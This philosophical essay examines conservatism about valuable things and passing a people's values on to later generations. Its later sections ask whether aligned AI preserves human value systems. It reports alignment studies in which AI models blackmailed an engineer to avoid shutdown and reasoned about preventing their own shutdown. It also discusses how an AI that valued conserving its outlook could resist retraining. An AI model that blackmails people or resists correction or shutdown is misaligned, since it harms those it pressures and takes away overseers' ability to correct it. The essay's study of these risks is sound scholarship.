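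*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study of two groups of electricity customers in California. One group had reliable service, and the other had much less reliable service at lower rates. The researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the first group and 58% of the second preferred the combination they already had, and fewer than 6% of each group wanted the other's. The two groups' tastes are very unlikely to have differed this much before they were connected to their electricity service.

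In another experiment, researchers gave some students a mug and others a bar of chocolate, then let them swap. About 90% kept what they had been given. Bostrom and Ord are more cautious about this result because the students may have become fond of their mugs, which would not be an error. They study errors of judgment, in which people wrongly think one option is better because it is the status quo.

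They propose a test for such mistakes. If somebody thinks it would be bad to increase human intelligence, we can ask whether it would be good to reduce it. Most people will say no, so they must think that a small change either way from the present level would make things worse. Since this could be true of only a few of the many possible levels, it would be quite a coincidence if it were true of ours. People who oppose both changes should therefore explain why the present level is so good. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

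A defence of the status quo can pass the *reversal test* in several ways. Natural selection may well have made the human heart about the right size for the body. The metric system may be better than the American one, but switching would be expensive. A change may also be too risky, if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains. Bostrom and Ord argue that none of these replies works for intelligence. Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, answers more generally that status quo bias may contain some wisdom, since such inclinations probably had adaptive value. Like the argument from limited knowledge, this reply supports caution only when we do not know which option is better, so it does not help Cohen.

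### Nebel's reply

Cohen thought the reversal test did not apply to his view, because Bostrom and Ord were concerned with judgments about how good the consequences would be. Nebel disagrees, because a world may be better in one respect if people do what they have reason to do. He accepts that conservatism supports status quo bias but argues that the bias is sometimes rational.

Nebel's argument depends on defining status quo bias differently from Bostrom and Ord. They count a preference as status quo bias only if it is inappropriate, which makes the bias irrational by definition. Nebel defines it as a disposition to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo, and leaves open whether there is a good reason for that preference. If Cohen is right, there sometimes is. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence can say that either change would damage something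 valuable that already exists, such as our present way of life, without claiming that the present level is the best one.

Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, since the benefits of greater intelligence might matter much more than the loss. It also doesn't rescue every preference for the status quo. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to make British drivers keep to the right without any cost or confusion. Their current practice of driving on the left seems to be no reason to refuse. The status quo needs to contain something valuable, and driving on the left is not an obvious example.

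Rejecting Cohen's thesis just because it agrees with a known bias would be unfair, since people may also be biased in favour of things that do matter. But if we would have the intuitions that support the thesis even if it were false, they are weaker evidence for it. Nebel himself warns that people may give the conservative principle too much weight and use it as a rationalization. He thinks injustice and harm usually matter more than keeping what is valuable.

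### Turning a people's values up and down

The reversal test suits values that people can hold more or less strongly. Suppose each family in a community gives a tenth of its bread to strangers. A reformer proposes a fifth, and the elders say this would be too much. They also say a twentieth would be too little. Under the test, they then need to explain why a tenth is right.

They might say that a fifth would leave their own children hungry in a bad year and a twentieth would leave travellers hungry in any year. If that is true, they pass. Or they might say only that a decent family owes a tenth. This explains why both changes look worse to them, but people used to giving any other share could give the same answer. Those brought up to give a fifth would say that a decent family owes a fifth, and would think a tenth stingy.

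Although it would be a coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the best one, the present level of a value predictably looks best to the people who live by it, because the standard they judge by changes with the level. The elders' confidence is therefore very poor evidence that they are right, though it doesn't show muddled thinking. A useful test needs a standard that stays the same when the level changes, such as how many people go hungry.

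The elders could instead give Nebel's answer, that a change either way would damage an existing valuable outlook. But a small change would damage it only a little. If the whole outlook has a bias of 15 in its favor and the reform replaces a hundredth of it, the bias against the reform should be only about 0.15. A larger change would damage more of the outlook, but Bostrom and Ord admit that their test is less decisive for large changes. The test is therefore strongest for small changes, where a conservative would lose the least. It hardly applies to replacing one whole outlook with another, because that is not a move up or down a single scale.

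When the bias is divided in this way, reformers can't evade it by going slowly, because gradual change gets the same verdict as a single leap. If they replace the outlook in a hundred equal steps for a total gain of 10, each step gains 0.1, which is less than 0.15, so the people should refuse every step. If the total gain is 20, each step gains 0.2, so they should accept every step.

Bostrom and Ord's second test is the *double reversal test*. They imagine that a poison in the water is about to make everyone less intelligent, and that people use a permanent therapy to cancel out the damage. Years later the poison disappears, so everyone will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would put poison back in the water to prevent the increase. Bostrom and Ord conclude that it would have been good to use the therapy even if there had never been a poison.

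Suppose, similarly, that robbers in the mountains begin to pose as travellers. Families grow wary, and giving is about to fall from a tenth to a twentieth. The elders prevent the fall by starting a yearly festival in honour of guests. A generation later the robbers have gone, but the festival still encourages giving, which will soon rise above a tenth. If the elders shouldn't stop the rise by abolishing the festival or spreading rumours about robbers, they seem to have had good reason to start the festival before there were any robbers.

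A follower of Cohen can resist the last step. By the time the robbers leave, the festival is a custom a generation old, and if it is valuable for its own sake, its existence is a reason to keep it that nobody had before the first festival. She can consistently say that the elders should not abolish it now and that they would not have needed to start it if there had been no robbers. But she cannot say that a tenth is the right amount to give, since she is content to see people give more.

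## What preserving values across generations would involve

Elders can decide how much bread a family should give, but their grandchildren will take up that decision, alter it or drop it without having agreed to anything. An elder among the mountain people who says "we must pass on our values" may want any of five things:

- a *record*, such as books and recordings from which somebody could learn what the mountain people valued;
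- *understanding*, which requires people who can explain the outlook and apply it to new cases, whether or not they believe in it;
- *practice among some people*, which requires at least one community that holds the outlook and lives by it;
- *an unbroken lineage*, in which each generation of mountain people brings up the next, whatever values result;
- *agreement*, in which most of the descendants hold much the same values as the elders.

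Keeping a practice going somewhere is much easier than keeping everyone in agreement. Suppose each of ten villages has an 80% chance in every generation of passing the practice on, and a village that drops it never takes it up again. If the villages' outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one still has the practice after ten generations is about 68%, while the chance that more than half do is about 1 in 4,600. Villages copy their neighbours, which would bring the two figures closer together, but an elder who would be content for the practice to survive in one village is still much more likely to succeed than one who wants most villages to keep it.

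### Which aims the earlier arguments support

If a value system exists only while somebody holds it, keeping a record or an understanding of it does not conserve it, though people may have other good reasons to do so. *The ethics of historic preservation* (Matthes, 2016) describes Janna Thompson's argument that a social contract between generations obliges us to understand and appreciate what our predecessors valued, unless weightier duties interfere. A descendant who thinks the old hospitality was excessive can meet this obligation by learning why her ancestors thought otherwise.

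The philosopher Annette Baier compares what each generation owes the next to a seed crop. She says that people who inherited public goods, such as a university, must leave "as much and as good" to their successors. The principle is attractive, but it would allow the mountain people to give their children a different outlook that was equally good. Someone who required only this would be treating value systems as Cohen's opponent treats statues, as things that can be replaced by others of equal value.

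Cohen's thesis most directly supports keeping the practice alive among some people. One community is enough for the outlook to exist, and a second mainly guards against the loss of the first. Any such community also needs a lineage connecting it with the present holders, since strangers who arrived at the same standards independently would have a separate outlook. People's attachments and the connection lineage gives them with their past are some further reason to maintain it, but lineage does not protect the content of their values.

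Agreement among most descendants has the least support. An elder who thinks everyone ought to be hospitable will want all her descendants to agree, but her reason is that hospitality is right, not that she wants to conserve an existing thing. Anyone who values diversity has a reason to want some descendants to disagree. The surest way to secure agreement would be *lock-in*, a state in which a set of values has become very hard to change, but it would also prevent the descendants from correcting mistakes. Whether the elders may impose their values at all is a further question.

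### A stake in people we will never meet

Apart from the record, all these aims require successors. Philosophers often appeal to beneficence, the duty to do good, to explain why we should care whether there are any. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler argues that what we already care about gives us other reasons. Many people love humanity and would be dismayed if it ended. Much of what people do also depends on successors. A scientist who begins work on a cure that will take eighty years needs others to finish it, and might see little point in starting if nobody would be alive by then.

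According to Scheffler, these reasons depend on a conservative disposition to preserve what we value. The summary of his lecture *Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations* (University of Oxford, 2015) acknowledges that this may seem paradoxical, since people usually think of conservatives as looking to the past. But a song or a tradition can't last for long without people to carry it on.

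Scheffler's argument gives us reason to want human generations to continue and flourish. How much like us they need to be depends on what we are attached to. The scientist needs successors who want to cure the disease, but they don't have to share her views on marriage. A grandmother may love her grandchildren whatever they come to value. Only someone attached to the mountain people's outlook itself has this kind of reason to want successors who hold it. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* asks how different from humans our successors could be before their existence stopped consoling us, and notes that Scheffler does not think robot caregivers would be enough.

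Cholbi (2015) argues that people who reject Scheffler's conservatism have equally strong moral reasons to want humanity to survive. If so, the fact that nearly everyone wants there to be future generations is poor evidence that they share his conservatism, and even poorer evidence that they want to conserve value systems.

### Preserving a culture so that it will continue

Many people who keep up old customs would say they do so because they do not want their culture to end. Jeffers argues that it is permissible, and even praiseworthy, to preserve a culture for this reason. He defends the aim against Waldron's charge that the results are inauthentic and Scheffler's charge that the aim is incoherent. If cultures survive by changing, it may be unclear what someone who wants to preserve one is trying to prevent.

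Jeffers's idea of preservation is modest enough to withstand both charges. As Matthes reports, it might include "the perpetuation of some" of a culture's historical practices. People who want this can welcome a great deal of change and still say that they are trying to prevent those practices from ending. It is also not inauthentic to keep some of what your grandparents taught you and drop the rest, since they probably did the same. Waldron's charge of inauthenticity would still be fair against villagers who stage a festival of hospitality for tourists but turn away travellers at night.

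Jeffers thinks that people who suffer from racism and colonialism can even be obliged to preserve their culture as part of their resistance. On Patten's account, a people's claim to be continuing their culture becomes weaker the more thoroughly a state has taken over their children's upbringing. Jeffers's argument helps with this troubling result because it implies that the state's injustice gives them a stronger reason to preserve what remains. But that reason comes from justice, so it doesn't apply to a comfortable majority whose values are merely changing.

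In *What Counts as a Collective Gift?*, Jeffers examines another reason to preserve a group's distinctive culture, from the American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois. Du Bois urged African Americans to hold on to their distinctiveness because it enabled them to take part in an exchange in which each race contributed something different to civilization. This reason depends on what a way of life can give to others, so it would weaken if they had already learned everything the group had to teach, whereas Cohen's reason would not.

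Jeffers also argues that we should recognize the cultivation of historical memory as a cultural activity. If so, a record and a living practice are less distinct than the list of five aims suggests. If the mountain people's descendants meet every winter to tell stories about famous hosts, they are keeping up a practice and not just storing information. But the practice is remembering hospitality, and they could continue it for centuries without taking in any guests.

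### When successors will have their own values anyway

Later generations will have values too, and Cohen's view may protect those as well as ours. He wrote that "future existents, and not just present ones" can be subject to abuse and respect now. As Bader noted, this extends the bias to anything that will exist whichever option we take. The bias does not cover things that will exist only if we choose a particular option.

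Suppose the government is building a road to the mountains, and the mountain people cannot stop it. Their children will go to school in the town, and a new outlook, partly the town's and partly the mountain people's, will inevitably replace the old one. Since the new outlook is certain to exist, it has the same kind of claim as the old one. Bader concludes that if the two have equal biases, they are on a par, and nobody has reason to regret the loss of the old outlook's particular value. If the new one's bias were larger, people should even be grateful for the replacement.

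That is hard to accept. Knowing that a baby will certainly be born next door doesn't lessen our grief for a dying friend. A follower of Cohen could instead say that the end of the old outlook is regrettable even though it is inevitable, and that the new outlook's claim is against being destroyed in its turn. She would then keep the most useful part of Bader's point without having to be cheerful about the change from the old outlook to the new.

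The new outlook's claim to be conserved could affect what the elders should do. Suppose they can leave money in trust for sixty years, to be spent then on converting their great-grandchildren back to the old outlook, which nobody will hold by then. The new outlook will exist whether or not they set up the trust. If it is valuable for its own sake, they should count its existence in its favour now, just as they do with their own. If the old outlook is worth 100, the new one is worth 110 and the bias towards what exists is 15, the trustees would be destroying something that counts for 125 to bring back something worth 100. Even if the old outlook were worth 120, they should leave the new one alone. It would be more consistent for the elders to spend the money on helping a few remote villages keep the old outlook, which would not require anyone to give up the new one.

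The case is different if the road, and therefore the new outlook, will exist only if the mountain people vote for the road. The new outlook then gets no bias in its favor when they decide, and a gain of 10 is too small to justify voting for the road. On Cohen's view, successors' values therefore have a claim on us to the extent that we cannot prevent them from existing, but that claim has no bearing on whether we should bring them about.

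Most parents are somewhere between these two cases, because their children are sure to differ from them but upbringing affects how. Suppose the old outlook will end regardless, and the mountain people can choose only between a school in the town and a school by the lake, which would produce different outlooks. It is certain only that one of the two new outlooks will exist. Bader uses cases like this to challenge Cohen. If we shouldn't regret losing something when we know exactly what will replace it, it seems we shouldn't regret losing it when we know only that one of two things will. But then the bias applies to a slot that something or other will fill, not to particular things.

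A conservative who regrets the loss in both cases avoids this conclusion, but she still has to choose a school. The bias favours neither new outlook as such. But if value systems can survive in part, she has a reason to prefer the school where the children would keep more of the old value system. If they would keep 40 of 100 commitments at the lake school and only 10 at the town school, choosing the lake school would conserve more of what exists, even if the town school's outlook were slightly better.

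In a note, Bader considers a case where we can affect only the timing of the replacement, and is unsure whether cherishing the old thing requires delaying it or whether delay would disrespect the new thing. For the mountain people, a ten-year delay might let another group of children learn the old outlook, and some of them might find a way to keep it going. This is a better reason for delay than there would be for keeping a doomed statue ten more years.

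### Changing the people who do the valuing

A new school may change what children value, but it leaves their capacities for thought and feeling much the same as their parents'. Human enhancement, which uses means such as drugs, genetic changes or implants to improve people beyond ordinary good health, might change those capacities too. Cohen saw it as a threat. In a passage that Pugh and colleagues quote, he considers a genetic change that would eliminate envy and says he would not want to remove all our bad features, partly, he conjectures, because they belong to the package that makes human beings the particular valuable creatures we cherish.

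Nicholas Agar develops a similar fear at length. As Davies explains, Agar thinks that some values are relative to a species, and illustrates this with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens turn humans into "pod people". Pod people are content, but they have no emotions and care above all about converting others. Agar does not think being one is objectively bad, but he thinks it would be a mistake for a human to become one, even if she knew she would be glad afterwards.

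Agar also borrows MacIntyre's distinction between external goods, such as prize money for winning at chess, and goods internal to the game. A player with a vastly enhanced brain might win more prizes but lose some of what human players now find in chess. Radical cognitive enhancement could also harm relationships. If one partner were enhanced, she might grow bored with the interests the couple had shared, and if both were, they might develop in different directions.

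Davies thinks the idea of species-relative values is unnecessary. He imagines a young radical who fears that she will grow up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. Ruthless capitalists are human, but she has the same sort of reason to resist becoming one as Agar thinks people have to resist becoming pod people. Her reason depends on how important her values are to her. The example is also a reminder that successors can reject what we care about without being enhanced, as ordinary children often do.

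Davies also distinguishes between indirect and direct changes in people's attitudes, which is useful for thinking about later generations. Petra wants to hunt tigers. If we persuade her that hunting them is illegal, she may give it up but still wish she could do it, which Davies calls an indirect change. If we persuade her that it is cruel, she no longer wants to, which he calls a direct change. He thinks that radical anti-ageing treatment would at most change people's attitudes indirectly, by making them too afraid of accidents to go out with the people they love. Radical cognitive enhancement might change their attitudes directly, so that they no longer saw the point of those relationships.

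The mountain people's hospitality could end in either way. In a famine they might turn strangers away and be ashamed of it, and they would probably open their doors again after the next good harvest. If they stopped seeing why a stranger should matter, a good harvest would not bring the hospitality back. Only direct changes like this second one threaten a value system. An outside observer who counted only how many strangers got a meal might not be able to tell which kind of change had occurred.

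A change in values can be harmful even if it is slow. Davies describes a young couple, deeply in love, who go into politics and over many years reach the point of staying together only to please voters. They regret nothing and look back on their early love as naive. Davies thinks that if they could have foreseen this at the start, they would have had strong reasons to resist it. The same may be true of a people who would be dismayed by their distant descendants' outlook, even if no generation is dismayed by its own children's.

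### Improving something without replacing it

Pugh and colleagues conclude that Cohen's view gives no sweeping objection to enhancement, partly because the things that exist now are particular human beings. People not yet born have no particular value to protect, so unless humanity itself counts as an existing thing, the objection covers only changes we make to ourselves. The same problem would arise for a people's values if those values existed only in individual minds. A value system that outlasts its individual holders avoids this problem because it already exists and the next generation can take it up.

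Pugh and colleagues also point out that we can improve something without replacing it. Cohen wanted All Souls to remain what it is, but not necessarily exactly as it is. Installing electricity did not threaten the college, but a glass tower in the main quad would, even if it were built over decades. Pugh and colleagues call changes like the first "organic", meaning roughly that they preserve enough of a thing's form and function to maintain our sense of a shared history with it. They admit that the idea is hard to make precise. Still, it suggests that a few additions could ruin an outlook even if all its original commitments survived. Counting the surviving commitments would not detect this damage.

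Pugh and colleagues say a conservative could reasonably reject changes that would radically separate future human beings from past ones, such as ensuring that all babies are girls. Looking for a stronger objection in later work, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, consider the idea that we may resist radical departures from human nature because it is ours, as we may favour our own family or country. *Bioconservatism, partiality, and the human nature objection to enhancement* uses this partiality to supplement Cohen's view, which it finds insufficient by itself. In the terms of Cohen's essay, this moves the argument from particular value towards personal value. Such partiality may justify us in preferring successors like ourselves, but it gives an impartial outsider no reason to share the preference.

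John Danaher uses Cohen's view for the opposite purpose, to defend enhancement. Davies cites him as one of several writers who defend it on conservative grounds. Danaher argues that automation threatens our present set of values, which we ought to keep even if other sets might be better. In his view, we may need to change human beings to keep what they value. Many people find meaning in skilled work, for example, and a hospital that buys robot surgeons takes that meaning away from its human ones. If drugs could give the human surgeons steadier hands and better concentration, the hospital might get better results without this loss. He makes similar arguments about citizens' ability to understand their government and about personal achievement.

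Danaher assumes his conservative premise without defending it. He also moves from Cohen's claim about existing valuable things to a claim about a "set of values", which is the step that the argument for conserving value systems has to justify. His examples do not really need that step. The surgeon's work is an existing source of value, and she could lose it while everyone, including her, still thought skilled work was worthwhile. Enhancement might then save her work, but the value people placed on it would not have been in danger.

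Pugh and colleagues also suggest that Cohen's view favours extending existing lives over creating new generations. On Bader's reading, this bias would at least not favour existing people over people who will be born whatever we decide, and Scheffler would add that our attachments give us reasons to want new generations. Living for five hundred years might let the mountain people preserve their outlook without heirs, but it would not guarantee that their values stayed the same, since small changes of mind can add up in one person over that time just as they can across twenty generations.

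## What preserving human values in AI systems would involve

The mountain people could train a machine to act on their outlook after they are gone, instead of living for five hundred years themselves. AI developers already try to make their systems act in accordance with human values, which they call *alignment*. But even a successfully aligned system can act on a people's values without preserving their value system.

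### The hostel after the last host

Suppose the mountain people build a hostel for travellers and train an AI to run it. They give it their proverbs, their songs and the records of three hundred years of quarrels, and the elders spend a winter correcting its answers. By spring it decides whom to admit, how to share out the bread in a bad year and what to do with a guest who turns out to be a robber. The elders can't find a case in which they would have decided differently. The young people then gradually move to town and stop caring about strangers, and the last old woman who lived by the outlook dies. The AI runs the hostel as before, and travellers notice no difference.

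If "values" means abstract standards, the AI has conserved nothing, because nothing was in danger. Nor would running a copy of the system in the next valley create a second standard of hospitality. If "values" means a code that people created, as stories are created on Thomasson's account, the code still exists, and it is the mountain people's own because the AI's version comes from theirs. But value systems better fit the stricter condition that a value system exists only as long as somebody holds it. Whether this one outlived the old woman then depends on whether the AI holds it.

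An executor can carry out a dead man's will without sharing his wishes. She may give his money to a donkey sanctuary even though she thinks donkeys are a poor cause. If the AI is like her, the mountain people's outlook ended when the old woman died, even though the AI still acts as that outlook requires.

People who accept a standard have beliefs, feelings and dispositions to act. The AI has dispositions to act, but nobody has shown that any AI has feelings, and philosophers disagree about whether one could have beliefs. Anyone who thinks a good host must feel something for a stranger who is cold will probably say that the AI does not hold the mountain people's outlook. Others may say that it does, even without feelings, if the standard guides its own conduct and not just its answers about what the mountain people would have done, and if it responds to arguments as believers do.

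That last requirement makes it hard to say what it would mean to apply the outlook perfectly. Suppose a war in the lowlands sends four thousand refugees up the pass in a week. The elders never faced anything like this, but if they had, they would have quarrelled about it and might have ended with a different view of what a host owes. If an AI always gave the answer closest to their past decisions, it would preserve a fixed version of the outlook, and Waldron criticized people who try to preserve cultures for doing the same. The AI could instead work out a new answer, which might extend the tradition, but nobody would be left to judge how well it had done this.

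### Teaching conduct and teaching reasons

Anthropic trains its Claude AI models partly on a document describing the values and behaviour it wants them to have. Anthropic states in *Claude's new constitution* that this document directly shapes what Claude does, but that Claude's answers may not always live up to it.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compares several ways of passing on such values. Its tests put a model in a fictional predicament where it can reach its goal by doing something wrong. In one, the model learns that the man about to shut it down is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved in 22% of trials across three such tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving properly in very similar predicaments reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning,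 the rate fell to about 3%.

In another set of examples, the user faces an ethical problem instead of the AI, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Training on three million tokens of this advice (tokens are the fragments of words that a model processes) improved the model's conduct as much as training on about 85 million tokens of predicaments for the AI. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit. The training seems to have passed on something more general than a list of forbidden acts, as parents hope to do when they explain a rule instead of just enforcing it. A model that had learned only such a list would gain little from discussing other people's problems.

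It is less clear that the models accepted what they learned. Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model might recite the constitution without internalizing it. They found that models that recalled it better also gave answers closer to it on open questions and resorted to blackmail less often, which is evidence against mere recitation. But the models answered differently depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, and this gap remained in a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Good conduct that depends on a name gives us reason to doubt that the model has accepted the values behind it. An AI host with a similar gap would know the mountain people's outlook much as a scholar does, but some of its conduct would come from elsewhere.

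Models can also learn different values from the same examples of good conduct. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about their developer's intended values before learning from examples, and two models given identical examples could end up with different values depending on the documents. The elders' corrections over the winter have the same weakness. The AI could match every decision they checked because it cares about strangers, or because it wants to keep a host from getting a bad name for being mean. These motives would lead to different decisions once nobody was left to give a host a bad name.

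Kutasov and colleagues found that training on predicaments much like the tests reduced misconduct in those tests but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on the advice examples worked better, though the researchers acknowledge that their tests cover a limited range of situations. An outlook learned in training can evidently extend well beyond the training examples, but nobody can yet rely on it to do so.

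### A practice needs people who can go short

When the mountain people took in a traveller, the host went hungry so that the guest could eat, and the neighbours thought badly of anyone who refused. The AI doesn't go hungry when it feeds a guest, and the village is empty, so there are no neighbours to judge it. Travellers are still guests, but the hosts' side of the practice has gone. Some of the grandparents objected to this loss when they imagined a hostel that fed every stranger while their grandchildren stopped thinking about strangers.

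A network of AI hosts might develop something similar if each had something to lose, such as the electricity it needed in winter, and if they held one another to account. Whether this was the old practice would depend on whether they shared the reasons for it. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) provide some evidence about how well groups of AI systems represent the values of human groups. They created about 1,200 simulated people, each with the background and values of a respondent to the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs. They placed each person's values on two scales, from traditional to secular and from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Three AI models then played these people in nearly 4,000 conversations on subjects such as water limits for farmers, and another model judged which values they expressed.

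Fewer than half of the simulated people clearly expressed their assigned values in their first two conversations (44% when GPT-4o played them, 45% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32% with Gemma 4 E4B). After that, only 2% to 6% changed their values, so a test that measured only change would have wrongly suggested that the values were preserved. The population's mix of values also shifted. About 20% of the simulated people were assigned moderate values on both scales, but only 7% to 13% finished there. The share who were both traditional and concerned with survival rose from 10% to between 18% and 39%.

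In a smaller test on 82 simulated people, Atif and colleagues gave the models the values without details of country, religion or class. GPT-4o then expressed the assigned values 71% of the time, perhaps because it was no longer combining them with its own assumptions about people with those backgrounds. The researchers only described the values to the models, and training might well instil them more reliably. But even a full description of a people is a poor way to get a model to represent their values.

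A conservative might prefer an AI that helped villagers run the hostel themselves. It could keep track of whose turn it was to cook and help settle quarrels over bread, without making the decisions. If it satisfied everyone's wishes so well that nobody ever had to give way, it would remove part of what made the villagers good hosts. But villages that left everything to AI might prosper, and the others might have to copy them. An AI powerful enough to stop this would itself be a bigger change to village life than the hostel.

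### Who brings up the machines

Patten had people in mind, but his test of who controls how newcomers are formed does not require shared ancestry, so it could include an AI that the mountain people had brought up. But one winter of corrections is hardly an upbringing. Language models first learn from an enormous amount of text from many places, and only afterwards from examples of how their developers want them to behave. The AI host is more like a foreigner who has taken a very good course in the village than a child who grew up there.

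AI models also do some of the teaching. Claude produced the advice examples that Kutasov and colleagues used by drafting users' problems, answering them and rewriting its answers to fit the constitution more closely. The rewriting was the most important step, since the trained model misbehaved in 19% of trials without it and about 1% with it. People still wrote the constitution and designed the procedure, so they kept control, as parents do when they hire a tutor. If models began to revise the constitution and choose the procedure as well, Patten's test would imply that the human lineage was ending, even if the values stayed the same.

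The constitution changes too. Its published version keeps nearly all of an earlier text that people called the "soul document", and is more than twice as long. But small losses can add up over many revisions, as they do over many generations, and a company can revise a document far more often than once every twenty-five years.

An AI could also help bridge a gap in a lineage. Suppose the mountain people's great-grandchildren return from the town and want to live by the old outlook. Modern Stoics have to rely on books whose writers are no longer alive to correct a misreading. The AI could correct the great-grandchildren's mistakes and object when they skipped the inconvenient parts. If the AI itself holds the outlook because the elders taught it, the lineage was never broken. If it is only an executor or a scholar, the great-grandchildren still have a better record than any people before them,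 but they are reviving an outlook that had ended.

### AIs as descendants

The economist Robin Hanson counts AIs as our descendants and points out that descendants' values have always differed from their ancestors'. If we accept this in our grandchildren, it seems unfair to demand that AIs keep our values forever. This is a good reply to someone who wants everyone in the future to agree with us, but it is less convincing to a conservative, who also regrets it when human grandchildren lose a valuable outlook. Such a change can be a loss even though similar changes have always happened.

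Human descendants also resemble us in ways that AIs may not. The mountain people's great-grandchildren know what it is to be cold and hungry, so they could see for themselves why a traveller needs a bed. An AI learns about cold from what people have written. How much this matters depends on whether an AI can come to care about travellers by reading about them, as people sometimes do with distant strangers.

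In *On green*, an essay about respect for nature and tradition, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith answers Hanson that not all change is progress. He describes the fear of a runaway AI as a conservative fear that too much will change too fast in the wrong direction. He also denies that we could avoid responsibility by letting AIs choose their own values from nothing, since either we or some other process will create those values.

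If an AI's outlook depends on how we train it, Cohen's thesis gives us no reason to favor that outlook before training, because Bader extends the bias toward existing valuable things only to things that will exist whatever we choose. But premise 1, that the existence of something valuable for its own sake is a reason to conserve it, is not restricted to human outlooks. If training produced an AI outlook that was valuable for its own sake, developers would have some reason to keep it even if they could train a slightly better one.

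An AI that accepted this argument about itself would have a reason to resist retraining. In one of the blackmail tests that Kutasov and colleagues quote, a model already reasons that it must prevent its shutdown because it could not pursue its goal afterwards. Conservatism about its own values would add a second motive. Other reasons can outweigh Cohen's, and the need to correct a powerful machine's mistakes surely does. But anyone who teaches an AI to conserve valuable things should make sure it also learns that the reason to conserve them can be outweighed.

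### Whether existing things can guide a choice

Carlsmith also discusses Cohen's view, grouping it with other attitudes that take guidance from whatever is already there. He feels the appeal of these attitudes and gives the example of the last male northern white rhinoceros. When it died in 2018, its keepers wept, although nobody weeps for all the possible species that never existed.

Carlsmith argues that Nature, in the broad sense of what is there, would include the result of any choice we made. If the fellows tore down All Souls, the empty site would be just as real as the college had been. He therefore concludes that Nature in this sense is "ill-suited to guiding any genuine choice".

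This is a strong objection to following nature in general, but Cohen's thesis is narrower. When the fellows choose, the college exists and its replacement does not, so only one of their options preserves an existing valuable thing. An instruction to respect the way things are would give an AI almost no guidance. But it could follow an instruction to give extra weight to valuable things that exist when it acts, if somebody also told it which things are valuable and how much weight to give them.

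Carlsmith notes that Cohen declined to say how much weight this kind of conservatism should get. Carlsmith allows that it may deserve some, but he thinks that people who really can replace a valuable thing with a better one should often do so, once they have accounted for uncertainty, the burdens of changing and people's attachment to the old thing. A college may face such a choice once in a century, and its fellows can argue about it for a year. An AI that advised thousands of communities would face such choices every day. Giving existing outlooks no extra weight would lead it to recommend each improvement as soon as it found one, while giving them too much would keep it from ever helping anyone change for the better.

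### Following values as they change

Other researchers want AI systems to change along with the people they serve. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, argue that developers should stop treating values as fixed, since a society may come to care more about the environment, for instance. They add that people often compromise their values temporarily and then return to them. In one of their examples, an employee who values honesty follows her manager's order to withhold information from a client during negotiations. An assistant that learned too quickly from her conduct would wrongly infer that honesty no longer mattered to her. It could make the same mistake about villagers who turned strangers away in a famine and were ashamed of it.

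An assistant that learns too slowly causes a different problem. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, present a mathematical model of it, which they developed at Google DeepMind. Let *V* be a user's values, *M* her assistant's picture of those values, and *E* the values that would serve her best in present conditions. Without the influence of other people or random changes of mind, the equations are:

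- change in *V* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)
- change in *M* = λ(*V* − *M*)

Because the assistant learns from what the user valued earlier, it pulls her back towards those values. If conditions change steadily, her values end up trailing them by (α + λ)/(λ*w*) time steps, where α is the strength of the assistant's influence, *w* is how quickly she learns from conditions, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of her.

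The table uses the paper's standard settings, λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05. In the last column, conditions partly depend on what people value, because institutions adjust to public opinion. The adjustment rate, 0.05 per step, is chosen here for illustration.

| Assistant's influence (α) | Steps the user trails behind | Speed of social change, compared with conditions that ignore opinion |
|---|---|---|
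| 0 | 20 | 1/2 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 1/7 |

Tomašev and colleagues present this as a model of lock-in, but under steady change the assistant delays new values without preventing them. Once the user is 120 steps behind, her values change exactly as fast as conditions do. If society adjusts to its members, change slows but does not stop. A conservative who relied on a loyal assistant to preserve her outlook would only postpone losing it. Sudden changes are harder on strongly influenced users. In a simulation of 150 steps, a population with α = 0.5 remained badly out of step after a large shock, while one with α = 0.1 recovered quickly.

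The proposed remedy is an assistant that updates its picture of its user faster and has less influence on her when she falls behind. But the model counts any distance from *E* as a loss, so it can't represent an old outlook worth keeping even though conditions no longer reward it. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claims and that resisting social change may sometimes be a moral necessity. On the mountain, the new road rewards people who ignore strangers. The recommended assistant would support hospitality less just when the villagers found it hardest to maintain.

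An AI that closely followed people's values as they changed would not conserve those values either. If the hostel's AI had followed the young people's values, it would have closed the hostel when they stopped caring about travellers. The elders have to decide whether they want an AI that keeps to their own outlook or one that follows their descendants' values.

### Learning from a system that has learned from us

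When people learn from an AI that has learned from them, they can mistake their own opinions for independent support. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes her own measurements and tells an AI what she believes. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. She treats the report as new evidence, although it already includes her view, so she counts her view twice. The AI then learns from her increased confidence, and the process repeats.

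Whether the group becomes certain of a false answer depends on how much the people and the AI trust each other. It does if the number of people, multiplied by the weight the AI gives each person and the weight each person gives the AI, is above 1. With 100 people, two weights slightly above 0.1 are enough. The mathematics assumes that there is a correct answer, so it applies most directly to moral questions if they have correct answers too.

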